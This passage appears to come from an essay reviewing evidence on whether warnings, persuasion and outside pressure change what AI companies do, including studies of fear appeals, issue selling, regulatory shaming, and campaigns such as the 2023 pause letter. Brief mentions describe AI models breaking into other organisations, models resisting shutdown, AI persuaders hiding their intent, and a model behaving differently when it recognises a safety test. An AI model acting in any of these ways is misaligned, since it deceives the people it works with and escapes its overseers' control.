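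The alarming message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest gain of any method. Its effect on belief was much smaller, since even the best of the 11 methods added only 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The alarming message also reduced the number of trees people planted. It lowered support for climate policies among people who had doubted climate change or were unsure about it, although it made even doubters more willing to share.

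Judged only by sharing, the alarming message would have looked like the best of the 11, but the tree results alone would have led the researchers to advise against it. Posting a warning takes seconds and is a small public statement on the ladder of response. The tree task is closer to safety investment because it takes more time.

People may have planted fewer trees because they felt their own efforts were futile, a possibility that Vlasceanu and colleagues mention but didn't test. They may also have run out of patience. The methods that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, and they included a cheerful appeal to work together, which is unlikely to have caused despair. Some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience may not explain everything. It was also hard for any method to increase planting, since about half of all participants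 completed the maximum number of pages anyway.

The researchers also asked academics and members of the public to predict the results for the American participants. Neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. People who warn about AI should probably be less confident that they know which message will make an engineer act.

### Making a distant danger feel close

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested whether people would act if the danger felt more personal. In their study, 1,654 American parents read about two versions of the year 2050, one with little climate action and one with a lot. Some read a factual report, some read a letter that an AI model had written in the voice of a stranger living in 2050, and others read an AI-written letter in the voice of their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

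Letters from parents' own children and letters from strangers both made parents feel more concern for future generations. Neither kind had a detectable effect on parents' support for a package of climate policies, or clearly changed whether they gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from their own children did no better than letters from strangers.

The experiment compared two ways of describing the same danger, so it doesn't show that describing the danger is useless. The result for donations is also compatible with a rise of up to about ten percentage points. The analysis included only people who had read both scenarios, with 659 in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups were about equal at the start, more people dropped out of the letter groups, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested or patient.

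*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) had more success in changing attitudes. Participants spent about six minutes writing a story about their own lives, with an AI system suggesting how it might continue. In the first experiment, 1,007 people imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, 894 people imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day.

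In both experiments, people who had written about the danger felt it was closer than did people who had read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with reading the story, writing raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Ashkinaze and colleagues changed the attitude questions between experiments, so the subject may not account for the whole difference in policy support.

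On science funding, attitudes hardly changed among people who already knew the issue, just as well-informed people at the Harvard talk changed less. Nobody in either experiment had to give up anything, so the results show only that people felt closer to the danger and, in one case, cared much more about preventing it.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026) is mainly about the gap between what people say and what they do. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults had short conversations with AI models. The models tried to persuade most participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty or nuclear war, and talked with the rest about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

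The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more favourable to the petitions. But the versions of the conversation that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

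These correlations are uncertain because there were so few versions. The true value could plausibly be as high as 0.5 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. The results for one strategy, giving people facts about the issue, are better evidence. In the second experiment, this strategy improved attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when, where and how they would act.

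Hackenburg and colleagues think the changes in attitude and the extra signatures came from different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Facts can persuade doubters who still aren't ready to sign, while supporters may need only a prompt.

Attitudes still helped to predict who would act. In the 63-country experiment, people who supported climate policies more strongly also planted more trees, whichever message they had received. But attitudes were a poor guide to which message would make people act.

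That is a problem for studies that measure only concern. We can't tell from the Harvard audience's answers whether anyone acted on their new worry, and Gates and Burns might have ranked the texts quite differently if they had counted readers who later started a safety project. Such studies are still useful for finding out which arguments people reject, but a researcher choosing between two warnings needs to count the actions each one leads to.

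Few researchers measure whether frightening messages change people's behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening message were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who received the same information without the frightening message.

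Even experiments that measure behaviour seldom require much of participants. In the first petition experiment, participants could click up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition, a far smaller sacrifice than postponing a model's release. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that effect was not statistically significant when the researchers left out the child poverty petition.

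People may also need to learn something from fear before it changes what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses a proposal by Baumeister and colleagues that emotions work mainly as feedback. A driver who frightens himself by overtaking near a bend learns not to do it again. A warning about a catastrophe that has never happened offers no such lesson unless the speaker adds one, such as which test result should stop a release.

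Telling people about their own contribution to a problem may not be enough either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, another large comparison of climate messages, found that information about people's carbon footprints did not change their behaviour. This is another reason to name a particular decision as well as the person responsible.

People who warn about AI risk can use some of the successful techniques honestly. For example, they can help an engineer who already worries about loss of control decide which safeguard to check and on which day, while leaving her free to refuse. However, the AI models in the petition experiments had instructions to hide that they were trying to persuade, and anyone who did that when giving a warning would be manipulating people.

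### Evidence on fatalism

Fatalists believe that the danger is real and that nothing they do will change it. A direct test would give people different warnings, measure both beliefs, and then offer them something useful to do. None of the experiments described here did all three, but some offer clues.

The clearest evidence of increased pessimism comes from the letters. In exploratory analyses, Powdthavee and colleagues found that parents who read either kind of letter thought good climate outcomes less likely than parents who read the factual report did, even though every letter described a good future alongside the bad one. But someone can think a disaster likely and still believe that her work reduces the risk. If the parents had given up, one would expect them to be less willing to donate or to support climate policies, and there was no noticeable drop in either.

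The drop in tree planting after the "doom and gloom" message looks more like resignation, though impatience could also have caused it. But in the health experiments, frightening messages usually had some effect even without reassurance, so resignation doesn't seem to be the normal response to a frightening message, at least when people can protect themselves.

Evidence that action works might prevent it. One of the 11 climate methods described successful collective action, such as the restoration of the ozone layer, and it raised support for climate policies among people who already believed in climate change to some extent. A comparable message for AI would describe how companies or governments agreed to limit a dangerous technology and kept to the agreement. In the petition experiments, however, evidence that individual actions make a difference produced fewer extra signatures than helping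 people plan. Signing a petition is so easy that people may do it without much confidence that it will work, whereas an executive would want much more confidence before delaying a product.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

The participants in these experiments were very different from AI developers. In the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues combined, the average age was about 23, and more than half of the samples consisted of university students. Frightening messages had a smaller effect on the general population, though this difference could be due to chance. Like the public in the tests of AI warnings, most participants lacked developers' technical knowledge and did not have income at stake.

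The actions recommended in these experiments also differ from those asked of AI developers. A vaccination protects the person who gets it even if her neighbours refuse, but the value of a pause in AI development depends on what rivals do. Telling a chief executive that he can pause and that it will work might be false, and he knows enough about the industry to notice if it is.

Some developers can do far more about the danger than a member of the public can, and this difference doesn't make them harder to persuade. A message that persuaded only one engineer in a hundred might still matter if that engineer ran the tests that determine whether a model is released.

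The health results probably apply best to requests that, like vaccination, call for a single action a person can take without waiting for anyone else, such as reporting a fault or adding a test before the next release. They are much weaker evidence about requests for a long delay, which a company must keep up for months while its rivals watch.

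## Studies of how companies respond to pressure and concern

An engineer who is convinced by a warning and wants to delay an AI model has to persuade her managers. Researchers have studied such attempts in hospitals, offices and technology firms, mostly on issues very different from AI catastrophe. They have also studied how companies respond to pressure from regulators, customers or shareholders.

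### Getting a concern to senior managers

Issue selling is employees' attempts to get senior managers to attend to an issue. *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) starts from the fact that top managers have limited time and attention, so what they work on depends partly on what others bring them. According to Psych Safety's summary, the paper is about middle managers two or three levels below the chief executive. The paper offers untested propositions and does not cover solutions, although Witte's model suggests that a warner should offer one.

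*Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) used two studies to examine what middle managers think about before they raise a strategic issue. The managers' most common reasons for going ahead were that top management was willing to listen and that the culture was supportive. *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001) then analysed 82 accounts of issue selling, which came from 42 mid-level managers at one non-profit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. These managers stressed how they had packaged the issue, whom they had involved and when they had raised it.

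The accounts show what managers believe works, which may differ from what does work. A manager may credit good timing for a proposal that succeeded because it was inexpensive. The 1997 result supports a more reliable conclusion because it is about managers' own decisions to speak. If people keep quiet when they expect nobody to listen, a chief executive who hears few concerns can't conclude that his staff have few.

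### Moral language and business language

Employees who want their company to do some good usually present the idea as a business opportunity. A safety researcher might argue that a serious accident would bring lawsuits and frighten customers away, without mentioning that it could kill people. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (*The money or the morals?*, 2019) tested whether avoiding the moral argument in this way works.

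Researchers ran several surveys and an experiment on issues such as protecting the environment, expanding health care and reducing poverty, according to a summary by Michigan Ross, the business school where two of them worked. The trade magazine retrofit reports that they asked more than 400 US employees whether they had ever urged their employer to act on such an issue. Moral language influenced managers more than economic language did, especially when the employee linked the issue to the company's values and mission.

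In slides on an earlier version of the research, Mayer (2016) listed results from five studies. The business case had no effect, while the moral case helped in some of them and did best when it fitted the company's mission. His chart of the results spans only one point on the rating scale, so managers saw only modest differences in how effective the appeals were. In the surveys, employees chose their own arguments. Those with sympathetic managers may have felt freer to talk about morality, and would have been more likely to succeed whatever they argued. The experiment is better evidence of cause, but its participants didn't have to commit a real company's money.

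Junior staff can use this approach too. The American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019) reports that the people who tried to make changes were lower-level employees, and that many succeeded. In a Rice Business article, Scott Sonenshein, one of the researchers, advises employees to listen closely to what their company says internally and publicly about its values.

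Several AI companies have published safety commitments that their staff can cite when they raise concerns. An Anthropic employee who thinks outside evaluators are getting too little access can point out that the company promised them access like an employee's. Her manager may find this harder to dismiss than a general appeal to prevent catastrophe. But a company's mission can support opposite conclusions. If the stated mission is to make sure powerful AI is safe, an employee can argue that it requires a delay, and her manager can reply that it requires finishing before a less careful rival.

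Mayer and colleagues think moral language works because managers anticipate feeling guilty if they do nothing. Playing on guilt can be manipulative, but reminding managers of a promise their company made gives them a reason they can check. They can answer that the company has kept the promise, or that circumstances have changed.

### More money, same routines

Managers who take a warning seriously may still respond to only part of it. *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), Clark Gilbert's study of American newspapers, distinguished two kinds of inertia. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* defines resource rigidity as a failure to change what the organisation invests in, and routine rigidity as a failure to change the processes that use those resources.

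When newspaper managers saw the internet as a serious threat, they invested in online ventures. But the sense of threat also made their routines more rigid. Senior managers took closer control, allowed less experimentation and relied on what the company already knew how to do, so the websites closely resembled the printed newspaper. The theory of threat rigidity predicts the more rigid routines but not the new spending.

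Suppose a warning alarms the executives of an AI company. They hire 60 people for the safety team and give it much more computing power. But product managers still set release dates three months ahead, testers still get the finished model two weeks before release, and the executive in charge of the launch still decides whether a bad result matters. The larger team finds more faults, and the company describes them in a longer safety report but releases the model on the planned day.

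This company has made a safety investment, the fourth rung on the ladder of response, and its budget would impress an outsider. To learn whether its routines have changed, the outsider would have to ask how often a test result has moved a release date and whether anyone outside the product team can stop a launch. Someone warning the company who can make only one request might do better to ask for a rule that failing a particular test stops the release than for a bigger safety team.

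The newspapers Gilbert studied were spending money to save their own business, while an AI company that slows down for safety may lose business to its rivals, so alarm might prompt less spending at AI companies than it did at newspapers. Gilbert also found that newspapers broke out of their routines more easily when they separated the online venture from the parent organisation. This remedy transfers badly to AI companies because a separate safety team, though it may think more freely, can't change how the company releases models unless its results reach the people who decide.

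Gilbert studied a small number of firms in depth, so his study helps explain how a budget and a routine can move in opposite directions, but it is poor evidence of how often they do. ESCP calls the study particularly influential but says it has limitations, which a later study tried to address by replicating it and extending it to other settings.

### A code of ethics and a remembered scandal

Companies and professional societies often respond to ethical concerns by publishing principles. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional computing society. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer.

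About half the participants, chosen at random, read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from questions programmers had posted online. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals.

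In one situation, the participants had to decide whether to build software that would evade a test. This resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal (Dieselgate), in which software in diesel cars detected official tests and reduced pollution only during them.

| Participants | Would build it | Unsure | Would not build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 17% | 3% | 79% |
| Students not shown the code | 21% | 9% | 71% |
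| Professionals shown the code | 43% | 2% | 55% |
| Professionals not shown the code | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would build the cheating software, even though 100 said that ethical behaviour is definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. Many of them evidently agreed with the principle but did not apply it to a specific request from an employer.

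This null result needs the same caution as Field's study of AI warnings. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the experiment could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed the share who would build the software by at least about 27 percentage points. In one situation about collecting users' data, 56% of all participants who saw the code chose one of the two options, compared with 42% of the others. Because the study tested 11 situations, one such gap could easily occur by chance, but it could also be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general statement.

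Knowledge of the scandal was associated with a much larger difference. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate after the questionnaire had chosen to build the software, compared with 12 of the 44 who didn't mention it. McNamara and colleagues suggest that helping developers connect their own work to well-known scandals might improve their decisions.

The study did not randomly assign which students knew about Dieselgate, though. Students who care about ethics may follow such news more closely, and would have refused anyway. A proper test would tell a random half of the participants about it. Researchers could run the same test in an AI company, perhaps with a story about a model that behaved well because it recognised a safety test.

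Volkswagen engineers objected to the emissions-cheating software to their managers but did not go to the authorities, and the company kept using it. By a 2017 count, the company had paid $30 billion as a result. Researchers estimated that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States.

### What technology staff could change

Three interview studies from 2021 to 2023 examined what happens when technology staff object. They are now dated as evidence about AI companies. The interviews took place before the leading AI companies had many of their current safety staff and policies, and most concerned fairness, privacy, surveillance or military use. But the studies describe obstacles inside companies that experiments with messages leave out.

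*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) collected concerns from 115 software engineers by survey and from interviews with 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an industry should exist. Engineers could often fix a bug themselves, but they had much less influence over what the company sold or to whom. The company's incentives and the engineers' insecure positions limited what they tried. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need more collective power to resolve problems, and that more training in spotting them would not be enough.

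Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Their companies had ethics policies, but these often had little connection with what product teams did. Product launches took priority, and managers rewarded measurable results, while ethical improvements are hard to measure. Ethics staff usually had to persuade other teams because they could not instruct them, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

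In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Much of the work they described was a reaction to bad publicity or outside pressure. Some did this work on top of their normal duties and got little credit. Outside pressure gave them an opportunity, but the company might then concentrate on whatever had embarrassed it.

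These studies can show where staff attempts to change something fail. Most of the people in them already thought the concern was valid, and many had a remedy in mind, but they lacked the authority to carry it out, and rewording the warning would not have changed that. The studies can't be used to estimate how often staff succeed, because people who struggled to change something are more likely to have a story for an interviewer than people whose manager agreed at once.

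Palisade Research's interviews cover the right companies and are much more recent, but a researcher's estimate of extinction risk doesn't show what she was able to change. A follow-up to the older studies would ask a random sample of staff to describe the last safety concern they raised, what they asked for, who decided, what the company did and what happened to them afterwards. It would include people who decided to say nothing, because Dutton's research on managers suggests there may be many.

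### Publicity about another company's violations

Johnson's study of workplace safety offers some of the clearest evidence that publicity can change what companies do. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fines employers who break safety rules. In 2009, without announcing the change, it began issuing press releases about employers whose fines reached a cutoff of about $40,000.

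*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this cutoff in place of a randomised experiment. An employer fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 have probably committed similar violations and pay similar amounts, but the second is much more likely to be named in a press release. If safety improves more around employers just above the cutoff than around those just below it, the publicity is the likely cause.

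Johnson studied workplaces near a publicised employer in the same industry. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that inspectors found 73% fewer violations at those within about three miles. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by only 48%. The effect of publicity weakened with distance. In a talk on the same research, Johnson (2022) said that workplaces within 50 kilometres improved about 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one.

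Johnson calculated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. The direction of the effect is more certain than that number. He told Safety+Health, a trade magazine, that the calculation involved some assumptions, and his earlier draft gave a conservative figure of at least 40. Inspectors also see violations only at the workplaces they visit, and a press release could change which ones they visit, a problem Johnson discusses in an appendix. He also found that injuries fell, which is useful support because that finding depends less directly on where inspectors go.

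The cutoff separates the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine only for the employer that OSHA names. Neighbouring employers learn from the same press release that OSHA is enforcing a rule and that breaking it costs money. The best clue to why they improved is that they did so only where unions were strong, so workers already had a way to put pressure on employers. Johnson concludes that employers wanted to avoid costly responses from their workers, who could use the publicity to make demands.

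A later working paper, *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025), used records of more than one million tips sent to OSHA to study how workers respond to press releases about violations. It compared counties where a violation led to a press release with counties in the same state where the fine fell below the cutoff for one. The sample covers 554 press releases between 2003 and 2023. After a press release, tips about workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15%, from 0.79 a month.

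That is about 0.7 extra tips for each press release over six months, or 400 in total. The extra tips appear to have led to more enforcement, since inspections prompted by tips rose by about 14%, and the violations and fines that followed rose by 21%. Johnson's neighbouring workplaces had fewer violations, but both results could be right if most employers became more careful while tips led inspectors to the ones that hadn't. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of safety by itself, because it also rises when inspectors get better at finding them.

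Heese and Leonelli also report substantially fewer injuries over the next two years and estimate that the press releases prevented 144. In their calculation, they mistakenly give the fall as 0.48%, but only a fall of 48% produces 144. A fall that large would be remarkable for a press release, so the estimate needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Tips rose mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and the rise was larger when a whistleblower had started the case. Workers sent more tips about the kind of violation in the press release but not about others. This fits Witte's idea of efficacy, since the workers learned which conduct to report, where to report it and that OSHA might act. Many had reason to doubt that OSHA would act. In an earlier survey by Leonelli of almost 4,000 employees, about half thought regulators were uninterested in acting against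 companies or unable to.

Heese and Leonelli found that the increase in tips was concentrated in states with high union membership, where workers have less reason to fear retaliation, and that it disappeared after about six months. They found no significant increase when news outlets ignored the press release.

### Naming without a penalty

If publicity works by informing people who can punish an organization, it should fail when nobody uses the information. American colleges provide a test, because since 2011 the US Department of Education has published two lists each year of those with the largest increases in tuition and in the net price students pay. Baker's *Name and Shame* compared colleges just above the cutoff for the lists with colleges just below it, much as Johnson did with fines. Being listed had no consistent effect on a college's affordability or enrollment.

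Baker calls the lists low-stakes. The enrolment result suggests that colleges could ignore them because being listed did not keep students away, so a college lost little. Perhaps few families saw the lists, or families had already chosen a college for other reasons.

*Reputational Sanctions in China's Securities Market* used share prices and interviews with people in the market to study cases in which the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges publicly criticised listed companies. It found that the criticism had significant effects. But the exchanges also regulate these companies. Investors may have reacted to the criticism itself, to the misconduct it revealed, or to the chance of a heavier penalty later, and it is hard to tell which from share prices.

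A bad grade on a safety scorecard gives an AI company a reason to improve if customers leave, recruits refuse job offers, investors complain or legislators take notice. If none of them responds, the grade may still embarrass executives who care about their reputation for safety, but the results from the college lists suggest that embarrassment alone is unreliable.

### Boycotts and private engagement

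A boycott pressures a company by threatening its sales. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King studied boycotts of US companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and this attention had more effect on companies whose reputations had already declined.

This suggests that the companies were protecting their reputation as well as their sales, but it doesn't separate the effect of the message from the effect of lost sales. When a boycott gets heavy coverage, more customers learn about it and the company also looks worse to everyone else. Organisers may also choose companies that they expect to give in, and journalists may write more about boycotts that are already succeeding.

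Customers could boycott an AI company, but they would find it hard to tell whether the company they switched to was safer. Few customers can check whether a company's newest unreleased model resists shutdown, whereas a shopper can check whether a store has stopped selling fur. A boycott that moves customers to a more reckless rival could also increase the danger. A demand that outsiders can verify, such as publishing test results before each release, would suit a boycott better than a demand to "be safer".

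*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) analysed 2,152 private approaches that one large investor made to 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009 about environmental, social and governance concerns. About 18% succeeded. Success was more likely when the company had a reputation to protect and the capacity to make the change. On environmental and social matters, it also helped if several investors worked together.

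Even without public shaming, the executives may have been responding to more than the arguments, because they knew that the investor owned shares, could vote against them and might sell. When investors cooperate, they add votes as well as credibility. To isolate the effect of the argument, researchers would need to compare the same request from investors with large and small holdings, and even then a large investor might get a more careful hearing for other reasons.

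The companies' share prices rose by about 7% more than expected in the year after a successful approach, and showed no such gain after an unsuccessful one. The changes may have been good for business, or managers may have agreed mainly to changes that cost them little. In either case, the study would be weak evidence that private engagement can persuade a company to do something costly, such as delay a model. Anthropic's shareholders have been able to sell their shares more easily since its November listing, but their influence over a release also depends on their votes and on whether they want the company to slow down.

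### Which results are likely to hold for AI companies

The findings about what happens inside organisations probably transfer best, because AI companies, like other large firms, have executives with limited time, product teams with launch dates and managers who can measure revenue more easily than a disaster that didn't happen. An AI company could therefore fund a safety team without changing its release process, and staff who expect to be ignored could keep quiet. AI companies differ in that some of their leaders already say the danger is serious. This should make the subject easier to raise, but leaders who have said it often may feel that they have already responded.

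Moral arguments that fit the company's mission may work well for small requests. Mayer and colleagues' results provide little evidence about whether such arguments could win a long delay, since a manager who feels guilty about continuing may still expect to lose to a rival by stopping. The evidence on codes of ethics is too weak to justify dismissing safety frameworks, which are also more specific than the ACM code that McNamara and colleagues tested. A framework that only states values would be more like that code.

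The large effects of OSHA's publicity depend on conditions that AI mostly lacks. An inspector who finds a guardrail missing can point to a written rule, and a neighbouring employer who reads the press release knows what to fix. In AI, by contrast, experts don't agree on which test results would show that people are about to lose control of a system. An AI company that reads about a rival's failure may honestly conclude that its own models are different.

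AI staff's scarce skills might partly make up for weak unions, because a company that can't easily replace its researchers has a reason to listen to them. Amodei's account of recruits who influenced other firms' practices also suggests this, though it is only his account. There are also few leading AI companies, and they watch each other closely, so news of a failure would reach all of them even without local newspaper coverage.

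The whistleblowing results suggest a practice that governments and companies could copy even before experts settle on a standard. When a company discloses an incident, it could tell staff which warning signs came before it, where to report similar signs, and what protection they would have. Someone at a rival company who recognised one of those signs would then know where to report it. Since the effect of OSHA's press releases faded within about six months, staff would probably need reminding.

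## Warnings from outside the companies

OSHA could fine an employer as well as name it. Most outsiders who have warned AI companies had no power to fine them, so they relied on open letters, grades and protests. The table compares five of these campaigns by the highest rung that any company they addressed reached within a year. It counts any move in the direction the campaigners wanted, whatever the company's reason.

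| Warning | Request | What companies said | What they did within a year | Rung | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023: Future of Life Institute, over 30,000 signatories | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Altman agreed with parts of it but said it lacked technical nuance | No joint pause, though OpenAI did not train GPT-5 for some months | Public statement | OpenAI was not training GPT-5 when the letter appeared |
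| One-sentence statement, May 2023: Center for AI Safety, researchers and company heads | Make reducing the risk of extinction a global priority | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed | Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks | Commitment | The signatories already believed it, and governments were also pressing them |
| Scorecards, from December 2024: Future of Life Institute and outside experts | Disclose more and plan how to control advanced AI | Google DeepMind said its safety work went beyond what the index measured | Meta and xAI published safety frameworks | Commitment | Both had already promised one in Seoul |
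| Hunger strikes, September 2025: protesters in San Francisco and London | Anthropic should stop; Google DeepMind should offer to stop if rivals did | Google DeepMind said safety was already a priority | Neither stopped, but Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would favour a pause that everyone joined | Public statement | An interviewer put the question to him |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025: Future of Life Institute, over 130,000 signatories | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | No head of a leading company signed | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and shelved a release | Costly action | OpenAI's own models had broken into other organisations |

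OpenAI went furthest after the 2025 statement, but probably had little reason to do so because of it. The company acted after a summer of break-ins by AI models and warnings from its own researchers. The two warnings from 2023 are more informative because they reached the same executives, two months apart, with different requests. Executives had to give something up to meet one request, but only had to sign their names to meet the other.

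### A request for six months

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every AI company to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

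The request was well designed in several ways. It named a particular action and a small number of companies that could take it. It was also conditional, so nobody had to stop alone. And it used OpenAI's own words, an approach broadly in line with research on issue selling. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The drafters quoted this and replied that this point had come.

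Future of Life Institute staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they believed the companies would themselves like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue. They thought a public commitment by all the companies would relieve that pressure. They suggested defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation in a training run, and argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

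The letter called for a verifiable pause but didn't say who would verify it or what access they would have. A chief executive who wanted to agree would have had to take his rivals' word that they had paused too.

The people behind the letter may also have made it less persuasive. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 signatories (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*). Hendrix (2023) described the institute as funded and advised by Musk, who had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month. A rival had reason to wonder who would gain from a pause, though Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers with no such company, had also signed. The institute also admitted that pranksters had added false names to the list and that some genuine signatories had qualified their support.

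Altman responded in April during an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He said that he really agreed with parts of the letter's thrust, and that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4's safety between training and release, according to Business Insider. But he complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He also said that an earlier version had wrongly claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and that the company would not do so "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He thought the letter left out safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4.

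The last of these objections is reasonable, because a limit on the size of training runs does not stop a company from giving an existing model new tools and more freedom to act.

In May Altman told US senators that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months. So for much of the period the letter covered, the company whose model it named may have been doing roughly what the signatories had asked. But if Altman's account is accurate, the letter can't have caused OpenAI to stop training GPT-5, because OpenAI wasn't training it when the letter came out. Altman also had another reason to wait, since he said at the same event that the era of giant models was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways, according to AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). The wait also wasn't the kind of pause the letter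 asked for, because nobody outside OpenAI could verify it and no rival had agreed to join.

Six months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that no pause had happened and that the race between AI companies had intensified. According to The Guardian (2023), the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark said executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. If he already thought so when the letter came out, it was aimed at least partly at the public and at governments.

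The pause letter's effect on AI developers is hard to measure. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, credited it with starting a global debate. In the same anniversary newsletter, the Future of Life Institute celebrated the European Parliament's adoption of the EU AI Act, but the European Commission had proposed that law in 2021, before the letter. ChatGPT had also reached a huge audience by early 2023, so a public debate about AI was likely even without the letter.

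### A request for a signature

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) noted that Altman had signed it after criticising the earlier letter for lacking nuance, though the one-sentence statement was hardly more nuanced. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, also signed.

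The simplest explanation for the difference is that the second request committed its signatories to nothing. It named no model, date or company, and someone who wanted to build AI faster than anyone else could sign it sincerely. But by May governments had also become more interested, and an executive who refused to sign might have looked careless next to rivals who did.

The signatures aren't evidence that anyone changed his mind. In a 2015 blog post, Altman had already called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The statement put that belief on record for several competitors at once. That could have been useful, because a joint pause requires each company to know that the others also take the danger seriously. But the signatories didn't say what they would give up if their rivals did the same, which those rivals needed to know.

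In the following year some companies made more specific promises. OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would give a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Seven companies also made voluntary commitments to the White House. The statement may have made it awkward for its signatories to do nothing, but the companies' safety teams and the US government were asking for similar things, and the record doesn't show how much influence each of the three had.

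### Grades, hunger strikes and a proposed ban

The Future of Life Institute began grading AI companies in December 2024. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades each company on areas such as risk assessment, information sharing and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Over the next year, OpenAI rose from a D+ to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C, and Meta from an F to a D.

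The index could easily get too much credit for Meta's rise. Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, two months after its F, but it had already promised in Seoul in May 2024 to do so by then. The panel also changed its criteria between editions, so part of any improvement could come from the new criteria. The companies improved least in the area that mattered most to the index's founders, which was planning how to keep very advanced AI under control. No company scored above D for this in either of the 2025 editions. A company can raise its average by publishing a policy it has already written, but nobody has a proven plan for controlling superintelligence.

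The hunger strikers had a much smaller audience. Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco in September 2025 and demanded that the company end its race for more powerful AI. In London, Michael Trazzi and later Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind with a narrower request, that Hassabis say publicly he would stop developing the most capable models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same.

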